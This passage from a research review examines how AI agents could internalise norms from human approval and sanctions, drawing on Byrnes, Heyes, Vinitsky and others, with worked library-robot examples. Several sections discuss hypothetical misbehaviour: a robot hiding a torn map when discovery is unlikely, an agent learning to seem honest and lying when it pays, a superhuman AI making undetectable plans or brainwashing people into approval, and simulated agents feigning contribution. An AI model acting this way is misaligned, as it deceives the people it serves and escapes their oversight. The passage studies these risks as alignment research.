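Janhonen arrives at a similar design from psychology. When nobody who might disapprove is present, he wants the agent to judge an act by the reaction of a permanent internal audience. He distinguishes three reasons why people keep to norms, which are fear of punishment, desire for esteem, and the wish to meet other people's positive expectations. Only the last, he says, works without an audience. He therefore suggests that the agent should aim for high estimated approval of the act itself rather than the praise that might follow. This is close to considered approval, except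 that the agent consults people it imagines.

An imagined audience has one advantage over a real one, which is that it can know everything the agent knows. The librarian may never open the atlas, but the robot can still imagine her seeing the torn map. To predict her reaction, though, the robot needs some experience of how people react to damage they have discovered.

Janhonen's example of an audience's effect is *Pushed to the Edge*, a television programme in which Derren Brown had people pressured into committing a staged murder. He thinks the pressure would have stopped working if the participants had known how many viewers were watching. That may be true, but people who behave well because viewers can see them are complying with a larger group. The imagined audience produces internalisation only if the agent still acts on that audience's verdict when it is certain that no real person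 will ever find out.

Janhonen also sketches how an agent's reasons for behaving well might develop, in an order borrowed from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into levels that people reach as they become better at thinking, and held that only a minority reach the highest. In Janhonen's version, the agent first blindly obeys the people who react to it, then internalises the norms around it, a stage he calls conformity, and eventually examines those norms and works out its own principles. He leaves open whether people should ever let a machine become that independent.

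Janhonen argues for only one part of this sequence: that sensitivity to disapproval should come before skill at reasoning about people, to avoid creating what he calls an "artificial psychopath". The rest is an analogy with human development, which he presents as hypothetical, and he doesn't say what would move an agent from one level to the next. The order may not fit current systems, since a language model can discuss moral principles before any user has reacted to it. Kohlberg's emphasis on reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the social intuitionism that Janhonen relies on elsewhere.

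An internal reward model could provide the missing mechanism for moving from obedience to internalisation. It does not help with the final move to independent judgement, because an agent whose only standard is its prediction of its caregiver's approval has no grounds for deciding that the caregiver is wrong.

### Approval Reward and pride

People sometimes keep to a standard that those around them reject, and Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, hopes to learn from how they do it. He imagines that somebody has worked out how to build an AI that learns as the human brain does, and asks what its programmers should reward. One of his candidates is *Approval Reward*, a drive he thinks people are born with. It makes a person feel good when a friend or someone they admire feels positively about them, and bad when that person feels negatively about them.

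Byrnes hypothesises that a brain circuit produces Approval Reward, but he acknowledges that neuroscientists have yet to identify some of the groups of cells the circuit would need. He argues for the hypothesis mainly by showing how much familiar behaviour it would explain, such as seeking credit, avoiding blame and following the norms of people one looks up to, as when thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

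Imagination turns the drive for approval into pride. At first, a person feels good when somebody actually approves of them. Imagining that approval gives a fainter version of the same feeling, and they can do it at any time. When people think about themselves, they tend to picture how they look to others, so they feel good when they imagine doing something their friends admire. With enough repetition, doing such things becomes part of their self-image, and they want to be that sort of person even when alone.

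Suppose Alex greatly admires someone who prizes honesty. He might well be able to win her approval by tricking her into thinking he is honest. But he can imagine her disgust at the plan, which makes it unpleasant to consider even before he deceives her. In this respect, Alex resembles an approval-directed agent. Pride makes the deception less likely, but other motives may still outweigh his discomfort.

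Byrnes wants Approval Reward partly to counterbalance sympathy. A powerful agent that cared only about how much pleasure people felt might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. An agent that also took pride in respecting people's wishes would have a reason not to do this.

### Pride and unequal power

Approval Reward might work only among people who can catch one another. Byrnes sets out this worry in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, who both represent views he has held. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because being caught is at least conceivable. An AI far more capable than people could make plans that were practically impossible to discover, so nothing would deter it. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into giving it. On this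 view, Approval Reward can get people of similar power to cooperate, but would not make a much more powerful AI treat people well.

The optimist replies that the drive also produces motives that don't depend on results. Some people are guided by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't be trying to manipulate the cartoon character, since it doesn't exist. The pessimist answers that such motives need occasional contact with reality, because people can start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers the counterexample of Lee Kuan Yew, arguing that he stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power. That judgement is contestable, and he is only one case. The optimist also suggests that if people need this contact, programmers might find out why and build an AI that doesn't need it.

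The torn map shows what is at stake. Reporting the tear costs the robot 2, while hiding it costs 10 if somebody finds out. Now suppose that hiding it also costs the robot 3 in lost pride, whether or not anybody finds out:

cost of hiding = 10 × chance of discovery + 3

This is more than 2 even when the chance of discovery is zero, so the robot always reports the tear. Now suppose a second robot has a fear of exposure that looks like pride, with a penalty of 30 times the chance of discovery. The total is then 40 times that chance, so this robot hides the tear whenever the chance is below 5 per cent. Above 5 per cent, both robots report the tear, so an observer can't tell which one has pride without testing them at a lower chance of discovery.

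The optimist's best argument re-examines the experience the pessimist began with. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with someone in public, even though he knows it will annoy them. If he were just afraid of disapproval, one would expect the opposite. He seems to be protecting his image of himself as honest and correct. The optimist adds that fear of being caught would be a poor substitute for this self-image in an AI, because a ruthless agent that feared exposure would just wait for a better plan.

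This is one man's introspection, and Byrnes says he may not be typical. It suggests that pride can work without much fear of discovery, but he has always lived among people who could catch him, so it doesn't show whether his pride would last if they couldn't. He thinks some motives of this kind can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

### How an agent could come to take pride in honesty

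Byrnes describes two routes to pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may take up wine because people he admires think highly of connoisseurs. Or he may already love wine, come to admire others who love it too, and then feel proud of being like them.

Byrnes distrusts the route through admired people, though it is the obvious one for an agent that learns from social feedback. His reason resembles Demski's point about labels, since "get the overseer's approval" fits every approved act, honest or not. He also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because the immediate reaction depends on how the agent comes across. An agent that took this route would probably end up seeking status, and would lie when lying worked.

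Byrnes prefers to start from a desire that doesn't depend on being watched. An agent might innately dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things. It could then come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes believes his own scrupulousness about honesty developed this way, but he is unsure of the mechanism and acknowledges that the scheme looks convoluted. Under this scheme, social approval would help turn an existing desire into a standard of conduct, rather than having to create the standard from nothing.

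### Correcting an imagined audience

Pride makes an agent independent of the reactions of the people around it, including their corrections. A commenter on an earlier post by Byrnes asked how anyone could ground imagined approval. If the imagined audience comes to approve of something that isn't good, no feedback corrects it. If the robot has misunderstood the librarian, the librarian it imagines will repeat the misunderstanding indefinitely unless the real one corrects it. The commenter also thought that people who work on hard questions in philosophy and strategy mostly want approval from living colleagues, not from fictional or historical figures.

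Byrnes replied that he was interested in what some people sometimes do, because it shows what a brain can do, and that he was not proposing a plan for building safe AI. Some people act on their self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. He added that this kind of pride grows out of a lifetime of real approval but is not a strategy for getting more. His reply fairly answers the point about what most people want, but it doesn't explain what would correct an audience that had gone wrong.

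The later notes present that problem as a dilemma for an agent that learns what is good or honest from labels people supply. If it keeps learning from the labels forever, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what people meant, and it will follow the labels. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they once did. For example, an agent that learned long ago not to "disturb readers" may not know how that applies to people who visit the library through a headset. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable, but if he has to choose, he leans towards continued learning, since people already live that way.

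This supports much of the commenter's point, because the imagined audience still needs real people to correct it. As a compromise, the caregiver could visit less and less often without disappearing altogether. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner mention that their framework allows for gradual withdrawal, but they tested only a sudden departure. Occasional visits might be enough to break up the loops that a poor internal model produces, but they would help less with an agent that could tell when a visit was due and behaved well only then.

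### How much developers have to build in

All these designs depend on the agent caring about approval, or about something else, from the start. We can partly answer what else it needs by studying people. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) challenges the view, held by many researchers who study human evolution, that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms. In an influential version that Sripada and Stich proposed in 2006, people get their norms from culture but inherit two mechanisms for handling them. One detects signs that a norm exists and infers what it requires. The other stores the norm and makes the person want to follow it for its own sake and punish anyone who breaks it.

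If this is right, training an agent on reactions may not be enough, because the agent will lack the mechanism that turns a reaction into a lasting standard. Supporters point to how people behave when nobody can catch them. Diners tip in restaurants they will never visit again. In experimental games, people give other players more money than they have to, even when the players are anonymous and meet only once. Some also pay to punish players for breaking a norm in games where they had no stake. Even three-year-olds protest when a puppet fails to do something the way an adult did it.

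These findings are good evidence that people follow norms without being watched, but weaker evidence that they inherit a special mechanism for it, because they could have learned to do so from social feedback. Three-year-olds have been praised and scolded all their lives, and adults play anonymous games with habits they formed over a lifetime in which others could usually see them.

Heyes proposes that people inherit something more general. In her account, the automatic processes behind normative behaviour have many other functions and occur in many species. Children build the processes specific to norms from their ability to reason and to understand other minds, through dealing with other people. She calls the result a *cognitive gadget*, a mental tool inherited through culture rather than genes. She aims to provide a framework for testing the two theories against each other, which she says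 nobody has been doing, and doesn't claim to have shown that hers is correct.

She also objects to defining norms as rules, because that assumes the mind stores something like sentences before anyone has checked whether it does. She would define normativity by behaviour, namely complying with standards, enforcing them and commenting on them. This definition suits research on artificial agents, because developers can observe all three behaviours in a neural network without first finding a rule inside it.

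The simulated learners fit Heyes's account in that their internal reward model used the same general-purpose design as their policy, with nothing designed specifically for norms. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built in both the motive, by counting the caregiver's approval as reward, and the switch to internal reward when the caregiver left. Reaching a green square is also far simpler than following most social norms, so the learners' success doesn't show that general learning would be enough for a library robot.

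Heyes argues that parents, teachers and other adults pass on particular norms and also help create each child's ability to grasp norms at all. If she is right, developers may need less specialised machinery but will have to teach the agent better. Frowns and ratings would be a poor substitute for what adults provide, since children also hear people explain norms, argue about them and make excuses for breaking them. Language models are trained on a great deal of such talk, which may be one reason they predict norms so well, but this training doesn't give them a motive to follow those norms.

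## Learning a group's norms from its sanctions

Children learn norms partly by seeing other people get into trouble, and an agent can do the same. If the library robot sees the librarian send out a visitor who was talking on his phone, it can learn that phone calls may be against the rules without provoking anyone itself. It doesn't need to know what the librarian wants or how much she values a quiet room.

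Learning norms from sanctions is useful when agents with different owners share a space. Many methods for getting learning agents to cooperate require each agent to see the others' rewards. But people can't publish their rewards from moment to moment, and companies may have to keep their agents' rewards private if those rewards were derived from users' data. Punishment, however, is often public, as when drivers honk at each other or diners leave one-star reviews.

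### Public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained groups of agents that could see every punishment but only their own rewards. The agents played a *Markov game*, a simulated world in which several agents act at once, their joint actions change the world, and each receives its own reward. The researchers added a public record of sanctions to the game.

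An agent has an opportunity to sanction another whenever the other is within range of its zapping beam. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. Each entry in the record lists who could have zapped whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it zapped. A single image is enough to record what the potential punisher saw, because agents in these games change colour according to what they have recently done. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to seeing a child with chocolate all over his face and disapproving of him for stealing a cookie, even though you didn't see him take it.

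Treating an agent's not sanctioning others as approval is convenient but crude, because an agent that is busy eating counts as approving of everyone in range. The record is still informative if agents sanction some kinds of behaviour more often than others.

### The Classifier Norm Model

Each agent in the *Classifier Norm Model* has two neural networks. One is its policy, and the other is a classifier that looks at a scene and estimates the probability, Ψ, that the group would punish the agent in view. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise

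loss = −average of [z × log Ψ + (1 − z) × log(1 − Ψ)]

where z is 1 if the observer zapped and 0 if it held fire. When the observer did zap, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Agents let most opportunities to punish pass, so a classifier could do well by never predicting punishment. To prevent this, the researchers give the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight. An estimate above 0.5 therefore means only that the group punishes a behaviour more readily than it punishes behaviour in general. If agents zap at 3 per cent of all opportunities but at 6 per cent of those where the target is grey, the classifier's estimate for a grey target will be about 0.67, even though observers let grey agents pass 94 per cent of the time. A few enforcers may thus be enough to set a norm.

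The classifier influences the agent through an added reward:

added reward = +α if the agent punishes and Ψ ≥ 0.5; −β if it punishes and Ψ < 0.5; 0 if it doesn't punish

The added reward therefore encourages agents to punish as the group does, but not to behave well themselves. They comply only to avoid being punished. A zapped agent freezes for 25 steps, and if it is zapped again within 50 steps, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25. An agent left alone would have no reason to follow the norm, unlike a learner with the internal reward model described in the previous section.

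Developers could penalise the agent for doing what the classifier predicts the group will punish, which would come close to minimising expected disapproval in Janhonen's sense. But the classifier labels other agents' behaviour as it appears from outside, so the agent would first have to work out how its own behaviour looks to others.

At the start of training, agents have no norm to follow and zap more or less at random. If they happen to zap grey agents slightly more often than others, the classifiers learn this pattern, every agent starts to earn α for zapping grey agents, and the difference grows. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It can create a norm from a small initial difference, but it amplifies whichever pattern appears first.

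### Two games

In the berry game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow. The more sites have a given colour, the faster each of them produces berries. A field of one colour therefore grows berries three times as fast as a field split equally between the three:

384² / (3 × 128²) = 3

Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and half get 2 for a green one. Any other berry is worth 1. The agents have to agree on a colour, and enough of them have to spend time replanting when they would rather eat. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is usually a free-rider.

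The cleaning game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has apples and two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster when agents clean up one kind and leave the other, but cleaning both equally doesn't help. Here too, the agents must agree on which kind to clean and get enough of the group to clean it.

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the model with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the added reward. In the berry game, the most common colour came to fill more than half the sites on average. In the cleaning game, agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. Collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards, rose in both games, though Vinitsky and colleagues show the gains only as curves, without figures. The return subtracts the penalties for being punished but leaves out the added reward, so agents couldn't raise it just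 by collecting α.

The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the agents must have improved by using zaps differently, not by fighting less. In the berry game, agents became more likely to zap free-riders and those who planted the wrong colour, which gave everyone a clearer reason to plant the right one.

In an earlier version of the berry game, agents had few chances to plant once nearly every site had the same colour, so they turned grey when they ate and looked like free-riders. They learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid this. The threat of punishment had taught them to look as if they were contributing, even when there was little useful work left. The researchers then changed the rules so that agents lost their colour less often as the field became more uniform.

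### Agreement on blue berries

No agent preferred blue berries, but some groups settled on them. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to label blue planting as approved, and agents then punish those who don't plant blue.

Agreeing on blue is still better than not agreeing, because a uniform field grows much faster. But a red field would grow just as fast, and half the agents would get 2 points per berry instead of 1, while the others would get 1 point either way. A completed switch from blue to red would therefore help half the group and harm nobody.

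Switching from blue to red is difficult. When half the sites are red and half blue, the field grows berries only half as fast as before, and whoever starts planting red gets zapped. Each agent can be doing the best it can, given what the others do, while the group is stuck with a colour nobody would have chosen. Vinitsky and colleagues noticed a little drift in the runs that were mostly blue, perhaps because no agent liked the colour, but conformity was usually enough to keep a group near its early choice.

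The classifier can't detect the problem because it learns from punishments and has no data on what anyone enjoys. A newcomer that studied the record would be right to conclude that this group punishes people for planting red, but wrong to infer that its members value blue. If the library's regulars glare at anyone who sits in a certain chair, the robot can learn to keep people out of it, but possibly none of the regulars care about the chair. This is a serious limitation for an agent that is supposed to learn values, because sanctions are good evidence of what a group enforces but much weaker evidence of what its members want.

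### Changing parts of the design

Vinitsky and colleagues tested three changes, with ten runs of each, but only in the cleaning game. In the standard version of that game, the classifier stops learning after 50 million steps. Letting it keep learning was the most damaging change. Collective return rose sharply early on, then quickly fell.

The researchers are unsure why. Agents may have kept zapping cooperators by accident after most free-riding had stopped, and the classifier may have learned from these accidents that the group disapproves of cooperation. Or the classifier may have forgotten that the group punished free-riding because it had no new examples once agents stopped doing it. When a norm succeeds, violations become rare, so an agent that has to keep learning from them has little evidence that the norm exists.

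Freezing the classifier avoids this, but the agent then can't detect when the norm changes. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a whole group of people switched conventions once about 25 per cent of them had adopted a new one. An agent with a frozen classifier would go on punishing people for following the new convention.

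Another variant trained each agent only on the sanctions it saw itself. These groups still did better than groups without the added reward, but slightly worse than groups with the public record. This is encouraging for a library robot that has no record of disapproval from other libraries, though it will have fewer examples to learn from.

The last change lowered α and β from 1 and 2, their values in the standard cleaning game, to 0.9 each. Collective return fell slightly but stayed above the baseline. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent could now gain overall by zapping a rival against the group's norm if that won it one more apple. The test doesn't separate the effect of making α and β equal from the effect of making both smaller.

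### Zaps and frowns

These results come from small simulated worlds with no human participants, where every agent knows which events count as punishment and doesn't have to work out whether a cough or a look of concentration signals disapproval. The motive for a zap is less clear, because agents also zap competitors to get at berries, and the classifier counts those zaps as disapproval too. The researchers suspect the early classifiers may have learned something as simple as "zap an agent that might compete with you for a berry".

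The signal is also ambiguous among people. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of car horns, which drivers use both to warn and to complain. Other drivers can usually tell which is meant from the situation, and an annoyed driver may add a rude gesture to make it clear.

An imperfect detector would make a norm much harder to learn. Suppose readers disapprove of a squeaking trolley 30 per cent of the time and a quiet one 2 per cent of the time, and the robot has the detector from the earlier example, which flags 80 per cent of real disapproval and 15 per cent of everything else. The flag rates would be:

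squeaking: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 34.5%

quiet: 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.15 = 16.3%

Readers disapprove of the squeak 15 times as often, but the robot's record shows a ratio of only about two to one. The robot could still learn the norm from enough examples, but it might see few of a rare offence. If its detector makes more mistakes with some readers than others, it could also learn to punish the wrong people.

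### Practice from pointless rules

Learning agents don't get much practice at enforcing a norm that others rarely break. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) found that an extra rule can give them that practice, even if the rule has no other use.

In their simulation, eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it reduced the value of each later berry to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which berry had caused the harm.

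The experiment had three versions. The first had no rules. The second had a taboo on eating the poisonous berry, and any agent that broke it was marked by appearing in a different colour to the others. A punished agent lost 35 points, whether marked or not, while the punisher gained 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not. The third version added an identical taboo on a harmless berry. Groups did better with the taboo on poison than with no rules, and better still with both taboos.

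Köster and colleagues explain this by arguing that enforcement skills carry over from one taboo to another, but compliance doesn't. To enforce any taboo, an agent has to recognise a marked offender, get close and aim, whereas learning to avoid one colour of berry doesn't teach it to avoid another. The harmless taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on. Once they enforce well, they quickly punish any agent that eats poisonous berries, so that agent can learn to avoid them without waiting for the poison's delayed effect.

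An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), reports a more limited benefit. Groups with both taboos avoided poison better throughout training, but their collective return was higher only in the middle stages. Even a justified zap lowers the group's return by a net 20 points, and a mistaken one lowers it by 55. The extra practice also seemed to make enforcement more reliable. Some groups with only the poison taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, while groups with both taboos did not.

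In both versions, the simulation marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the agents, unlike real newcomers, did not have to discover the rules. Societies also have informal rules about how to enforce norms, known as metanorms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* explores whether people who watch others punish certain violations work out general rules that they can apply to new violations.

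An earlier paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), gives another reason for keeping *silly rules*, which are rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. A member of a group has to judge whether the others will enforce the rules that matter, and may do better to leave if they won't. If people seldom break the important rules, members have little evidence about enforcement. Silly rules give them more chances to see whether it still works. In simulations, these rules helped groups keep their members after a shock to confidence in the group.

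Suppose a new reader thinks it equally likely that the library enforces its rules nine times in ten or one time in ten. Nobody has torn an atlas in years, but in her first week she sees the librarian tell three visitors to take off their hats. If the librarian is equally strict about everything, the probability that she enforces the rules most of the time rises to:

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 99.9%

The inference depends on that condition. A librarian who enjoys telling people to remove their hats may do nothing about a torn atlas, in which case seeing the hat rule enforced gives library users false confidence that the books are protected too.

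Both arguments give developers a reason not to filter out arbitrary norms as noise. They don't show that a group benefits from every pointless rule, because enforcing each one puts a burden on someone.

### Inferring rules from what people avoid

A newcomer can also learn a norm without seeing anyone punished. If hungry people keep walking past ripe apples in someone else's garden, there is probably a rule against taking them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that reason this way in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. The agents assume that everyone else follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests, and infer which norms would explain what the others do.

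Their agents consider 68 explicit rules, such as a ban on entering another agent's territory to get apples or an obligation for cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted. They use Bayes' rule to update their belief in each one separately. To estimate how likely another agent's action would be if a rule held, an agent works out how good each possible action would be for the other agent under that rule, and assumes better actions are more likely. This requires a fair idea of what the others want, which a Classifier Norm Model agent doesn't need.

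Suppose a hungry agent would pass up an apple on foreign territory 95 per cent of the time if the rule existed and 20 per cent if it didn't. A newcomer starts with a 5 per cent belief in the rule. Seeing one agent walk past raises this to 20 per cent, and seeing four raises it to about 96 per cent. The newcomer would learn nothing from agents that didn't want apples.

The researchers placed one learner among three experienced agents that followed five norms. Within 300 steps, the learner was confident of most of the norms, whereas methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error can need millions of steps. It had more trouble learning that a farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty did not exist.

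The learner also inferred many rules that nobody had adopted. By the end it had identified 83 per cent of the active norms, but only 32 per cent of the rules it inferred with confidence were active. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, this share was 6 per cent. Some of these errors were harmless, since a duty to clean at 30 per cent pollution overlaps with a duty to clean at 40 per cent. Others came from coincidence. The learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, only because regular cleaning meant the river never got that dirty. Evidence of punishment would help here, since agents wouldn't punish anyone for breaking a rule they hadn't adopted.

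Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give their agents an internal penalty for breaking any rule the agents believe in, so the agents comply even when nobody can punish them. They argue that developers can often design machines to want to comply, leaving only the content of the norms to be learned. But an agent that feels bound by every rule it infers will also follow the ones it infers wrongly. Like the blue planters, three novices who started with no norms converged on a shared set without finding out whether the rules were any good, and many of the rules served no purpose.

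Prohibitions spread more easily than obligations. In groups where new agents gradually replaced old ones, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The groups forgot their obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because newcomers could learn their duties only from the few agents in the same role. Similarly, a library robot would have many chances to learn from readers not to shout, but fewer to learn from other staff what to do with a lost child.

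The main advantage of explicit rules is that people can read and correct them. A librarian who found "nobody may move when the river is dirty" on the robot's list could delete it, but she couldn't delete a pattern spread across a neural network's connections. The disadvantage is that developers must supply a language that lets the agent express the right rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could help by representing norms in ordinary words.

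### The theory of appropriateness

Joel Leibo helped develop the Classifier Norm Model and worked on both versions of the study of silly rules. In their 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by all of that work, that agents follow norms because they are maximising a reward. They object that the researcher has to choose the rewards, and that small changes to the numbers can change the result. The choice of α and β is an example.

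They propose that people act by *predictive pattern completion*, much as a language model continues a text. A person retrieves relevant memories, asks, in effect, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", and acts on the predicted answer. In one of their examples, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembers that apples are forbidden, that will affect her actions in many other situations too.

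On this account, a sanction works by changing what people expect someone in their position to do. Bystanders also learn from it what is acceptable, without being punished themselves. An action counts as normative if a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning support it. An earlier version of the theory appears in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024).

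Leibo and colleagues want to explain why norms vary with the situation, are often arbitrary, usually work automatically, can change quickly and depend on sanctions. Part of their answer is a distinction between explicit norms, which people can state and recall, and implicit ones, which repeated experience has built into the network. A library visitor may have to remember a sign that bans phones but keeps a polite distance from other readers without thinking. An agent might therefore keep an implicit norm when nobody is watching, since a pattern stored in its network doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Whether it does will still depend on whether it treats an empty room as the same sort of situation.

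The researchers argue that their theory is simpler than its rivals because it doesn't start from rewards or preferences. This seems only partly right. The theory avoids a few hand-chosen numbers, but it starts with a network trained on an enormous record of human culture, which already contains most of the norms. The researchers accept that their theory explains less about where culture first came from. They also claim that it can explain everything that reward explains. If so, it will be hard to find behaviour that shows which account is correct.

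The harder problem for developers is that an agent that does what people like it do will tend to conform. It could follow norms fluently, and could question them when it had learned that people like it do so in similar situations. But the theory treats standards of reasoning as norms too, so the agent would have no independent standard for judging its group.

### A newcomer among language models

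If people complete patterns much as language models do, language models might join a new community easily. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with norms that could not have appeared in any model's training. Two language-model agents discussed difficult exam questions and shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule. One rule was to replace "because" with the invented word "brimble", and another was to write more than 400 words. A newcomer that broke the rule received only "No response." The newcomer was a much smaller model and answered more questions correctly when the others helped, so it had a good reason to learn the rule.

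Newcomers given only a memory of the last ten debates largely failed to follow the rules, even with a frontier model, Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the community's norm. They tried several designs, including one that compared accepted messages with refused ones and one that tracked what each of the other agents seemed to believe. These helped considerably, but the results varied with the kind of rule and the model that did the editing.

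The researchers next gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied those too. In one case the only real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer's description of the norm also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Models that followed the real norm better generally copied more of the irrelevant habits. The designs that took refusals into account copied somewhat less, so the sanctions had some effect, but not enough to stop the copying.

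The newcomer could have avoided this mistake by reasoning that every member follows the real norm, so a habit that only one member has can't be required. If it knew that exactly one of the four features mattered, it could also have found the norm by sending two test messages. In the first, it could leave out two features and see whether the others refused to answer. In the second, it could test one of the two remaining candidates. Wynn and colleagues didn't give newcomers a way to plan such tests and leave that to future work.

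To make imitation a disadvantage, the researchers also limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. A newcomer that understood the norm would have dropped the sonnet. Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly every version, and by more than half for the model that had previously done best. Some of the fall may reflect trouble fitting an answer into 200 words, but the researchers take it as evidence that the models were imitating without working out what the group enforced.

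Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they copy less when they lose something by it. This difference is a difficulty for the theory of appropriateness, which uses language models as its model of the human mind. Leibo and colleagues could reply that people absorb norms through long experience, whereas Wynn's newcomers had seen only a few recent debates and had not been trained on the refusals. A fairer test would train a language model on a community's sanctions over a long period, then move it to a community with different rules. Until then, the newcomers' failure is better evidence of what current models can pick up from context than of what they could learn from sanctions.

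Wynn and colleagues' newcomers also had an easier task than most real ones, because every member of the community enforced the same rule and always refused to answer when the newcomer broke it. A newcomer in a divided community would also have to decide whose refusals to take seriously, and language models tend to yield to a majority, as the next section describes.

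## Deciding whose disapproval counts and when not to conform

The library's readers disagree about what the robot should do, so a robot that minimises disapproval has to combine their reactions. Its developers must decide whether it answers to the reader in front of it or to the wider public, and whether it follows local customs or general ones. They must also decide whether everyone's disapproval counts equally, and how much disapproval should stop the robot from acting.

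### A loud minority

Suppose the robot can vacuum the reading room at lunchtime (option A) or first thing in the morning (option B). Ninety readers object to A, and each of them says so 5 per cent of the time. Ten object to B, and each says so 80 per cent of the time. On an average day with each option, the robot hears:

objections to A: 90 × 0.05 = 4.5

objections to B: 10 × 0.80 = 8

Suppose a robot decides when to vacuum by counting complaints. Vacuuming at lunchtime draws an expected 4.5 complaints and the alternative draws 8, so the robot vacuums at lunchtime, even though nine in ten readers dislike it. The count is misleading because only 5% of the readers who dislike lunchtime vacuuming complain, compared with 80% of those who dislike the alternative. The robot can correct for this by dividing each count by its complaint rate, which shows that 90 readers dislike lunchtime vacuuming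 (4.5 / 0.05) and 10 dislike the alternative (8 / 0.80).

But the robot has to know the rates at which people speak up. If it assumes that everyone speaks up 20 per cent of the time, it will estimate 22.5 objectors to A and 40 to B, and still choose A. It can't work out the rates from the complaints alone, because an average of 4.5 complaints could come from ninety people who seldom complain or from five who nearly always do. Developers could estimate the rates by asking a random sample of readers what they think and comparing the answers with the complaints, though the rates may vary by subject.

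Even with the right rates, one day's estimate is poor. The number of complaints about A has a standard deviation of about 2, which becomes about 41 after the division. On a day with two complaints the robot would estimate 40 objectors, and on a day with seven it would estimate 140, which is more than the library's total number of readers. The estimate for B has a standard deviation of only 1.6. The correction is therefore least reliable for the quiet readers it is meant to help, and the robot would need many days of data to estimate accurately how many of them object.

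The correction also raises questions of fairness. It gives each complaint from a quiet reader 16 times the weight of one from a loud reader, so anyone who can pass as quiet gains influence. If the robot estimates a rate for each person, it has to keep a record of who complained. If it estimates rates for groups, it will misjudge a quiet member of a loud group. Janhonen thinks such biases are manageable because people already cope with them when they enforce norms on each other. He also hopes that fleeting facial expressions will help an agent discount exaggerated complaints, which seems optimistic given how faint the signal in people's faces was in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

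The number of objectors isn't enough to choose between A and B either. Suppose lunchtime vacuuming (A) mildly irritates the ninety, while the dust from morning vacuuming (B) gives the ten asthma attacks. If irritation counts as 1 and an attack as 20, A does 90 units of harm and B does 200. Weighting people by their stake therefore favours A, although weighting them equally favours B. The uncorrected count also favoured A, perhaps because people who suffer more complain more. Dividing by the reaction rate removes that information along with the differences in temperament.

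### How preference learning combines disagreement

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons combine those people's conflicting preferences, even if they haven't considered how to do so. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's inputs, such as who made a comparison. They prove that a model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in everybody's ranking. Here, an option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any option any score.

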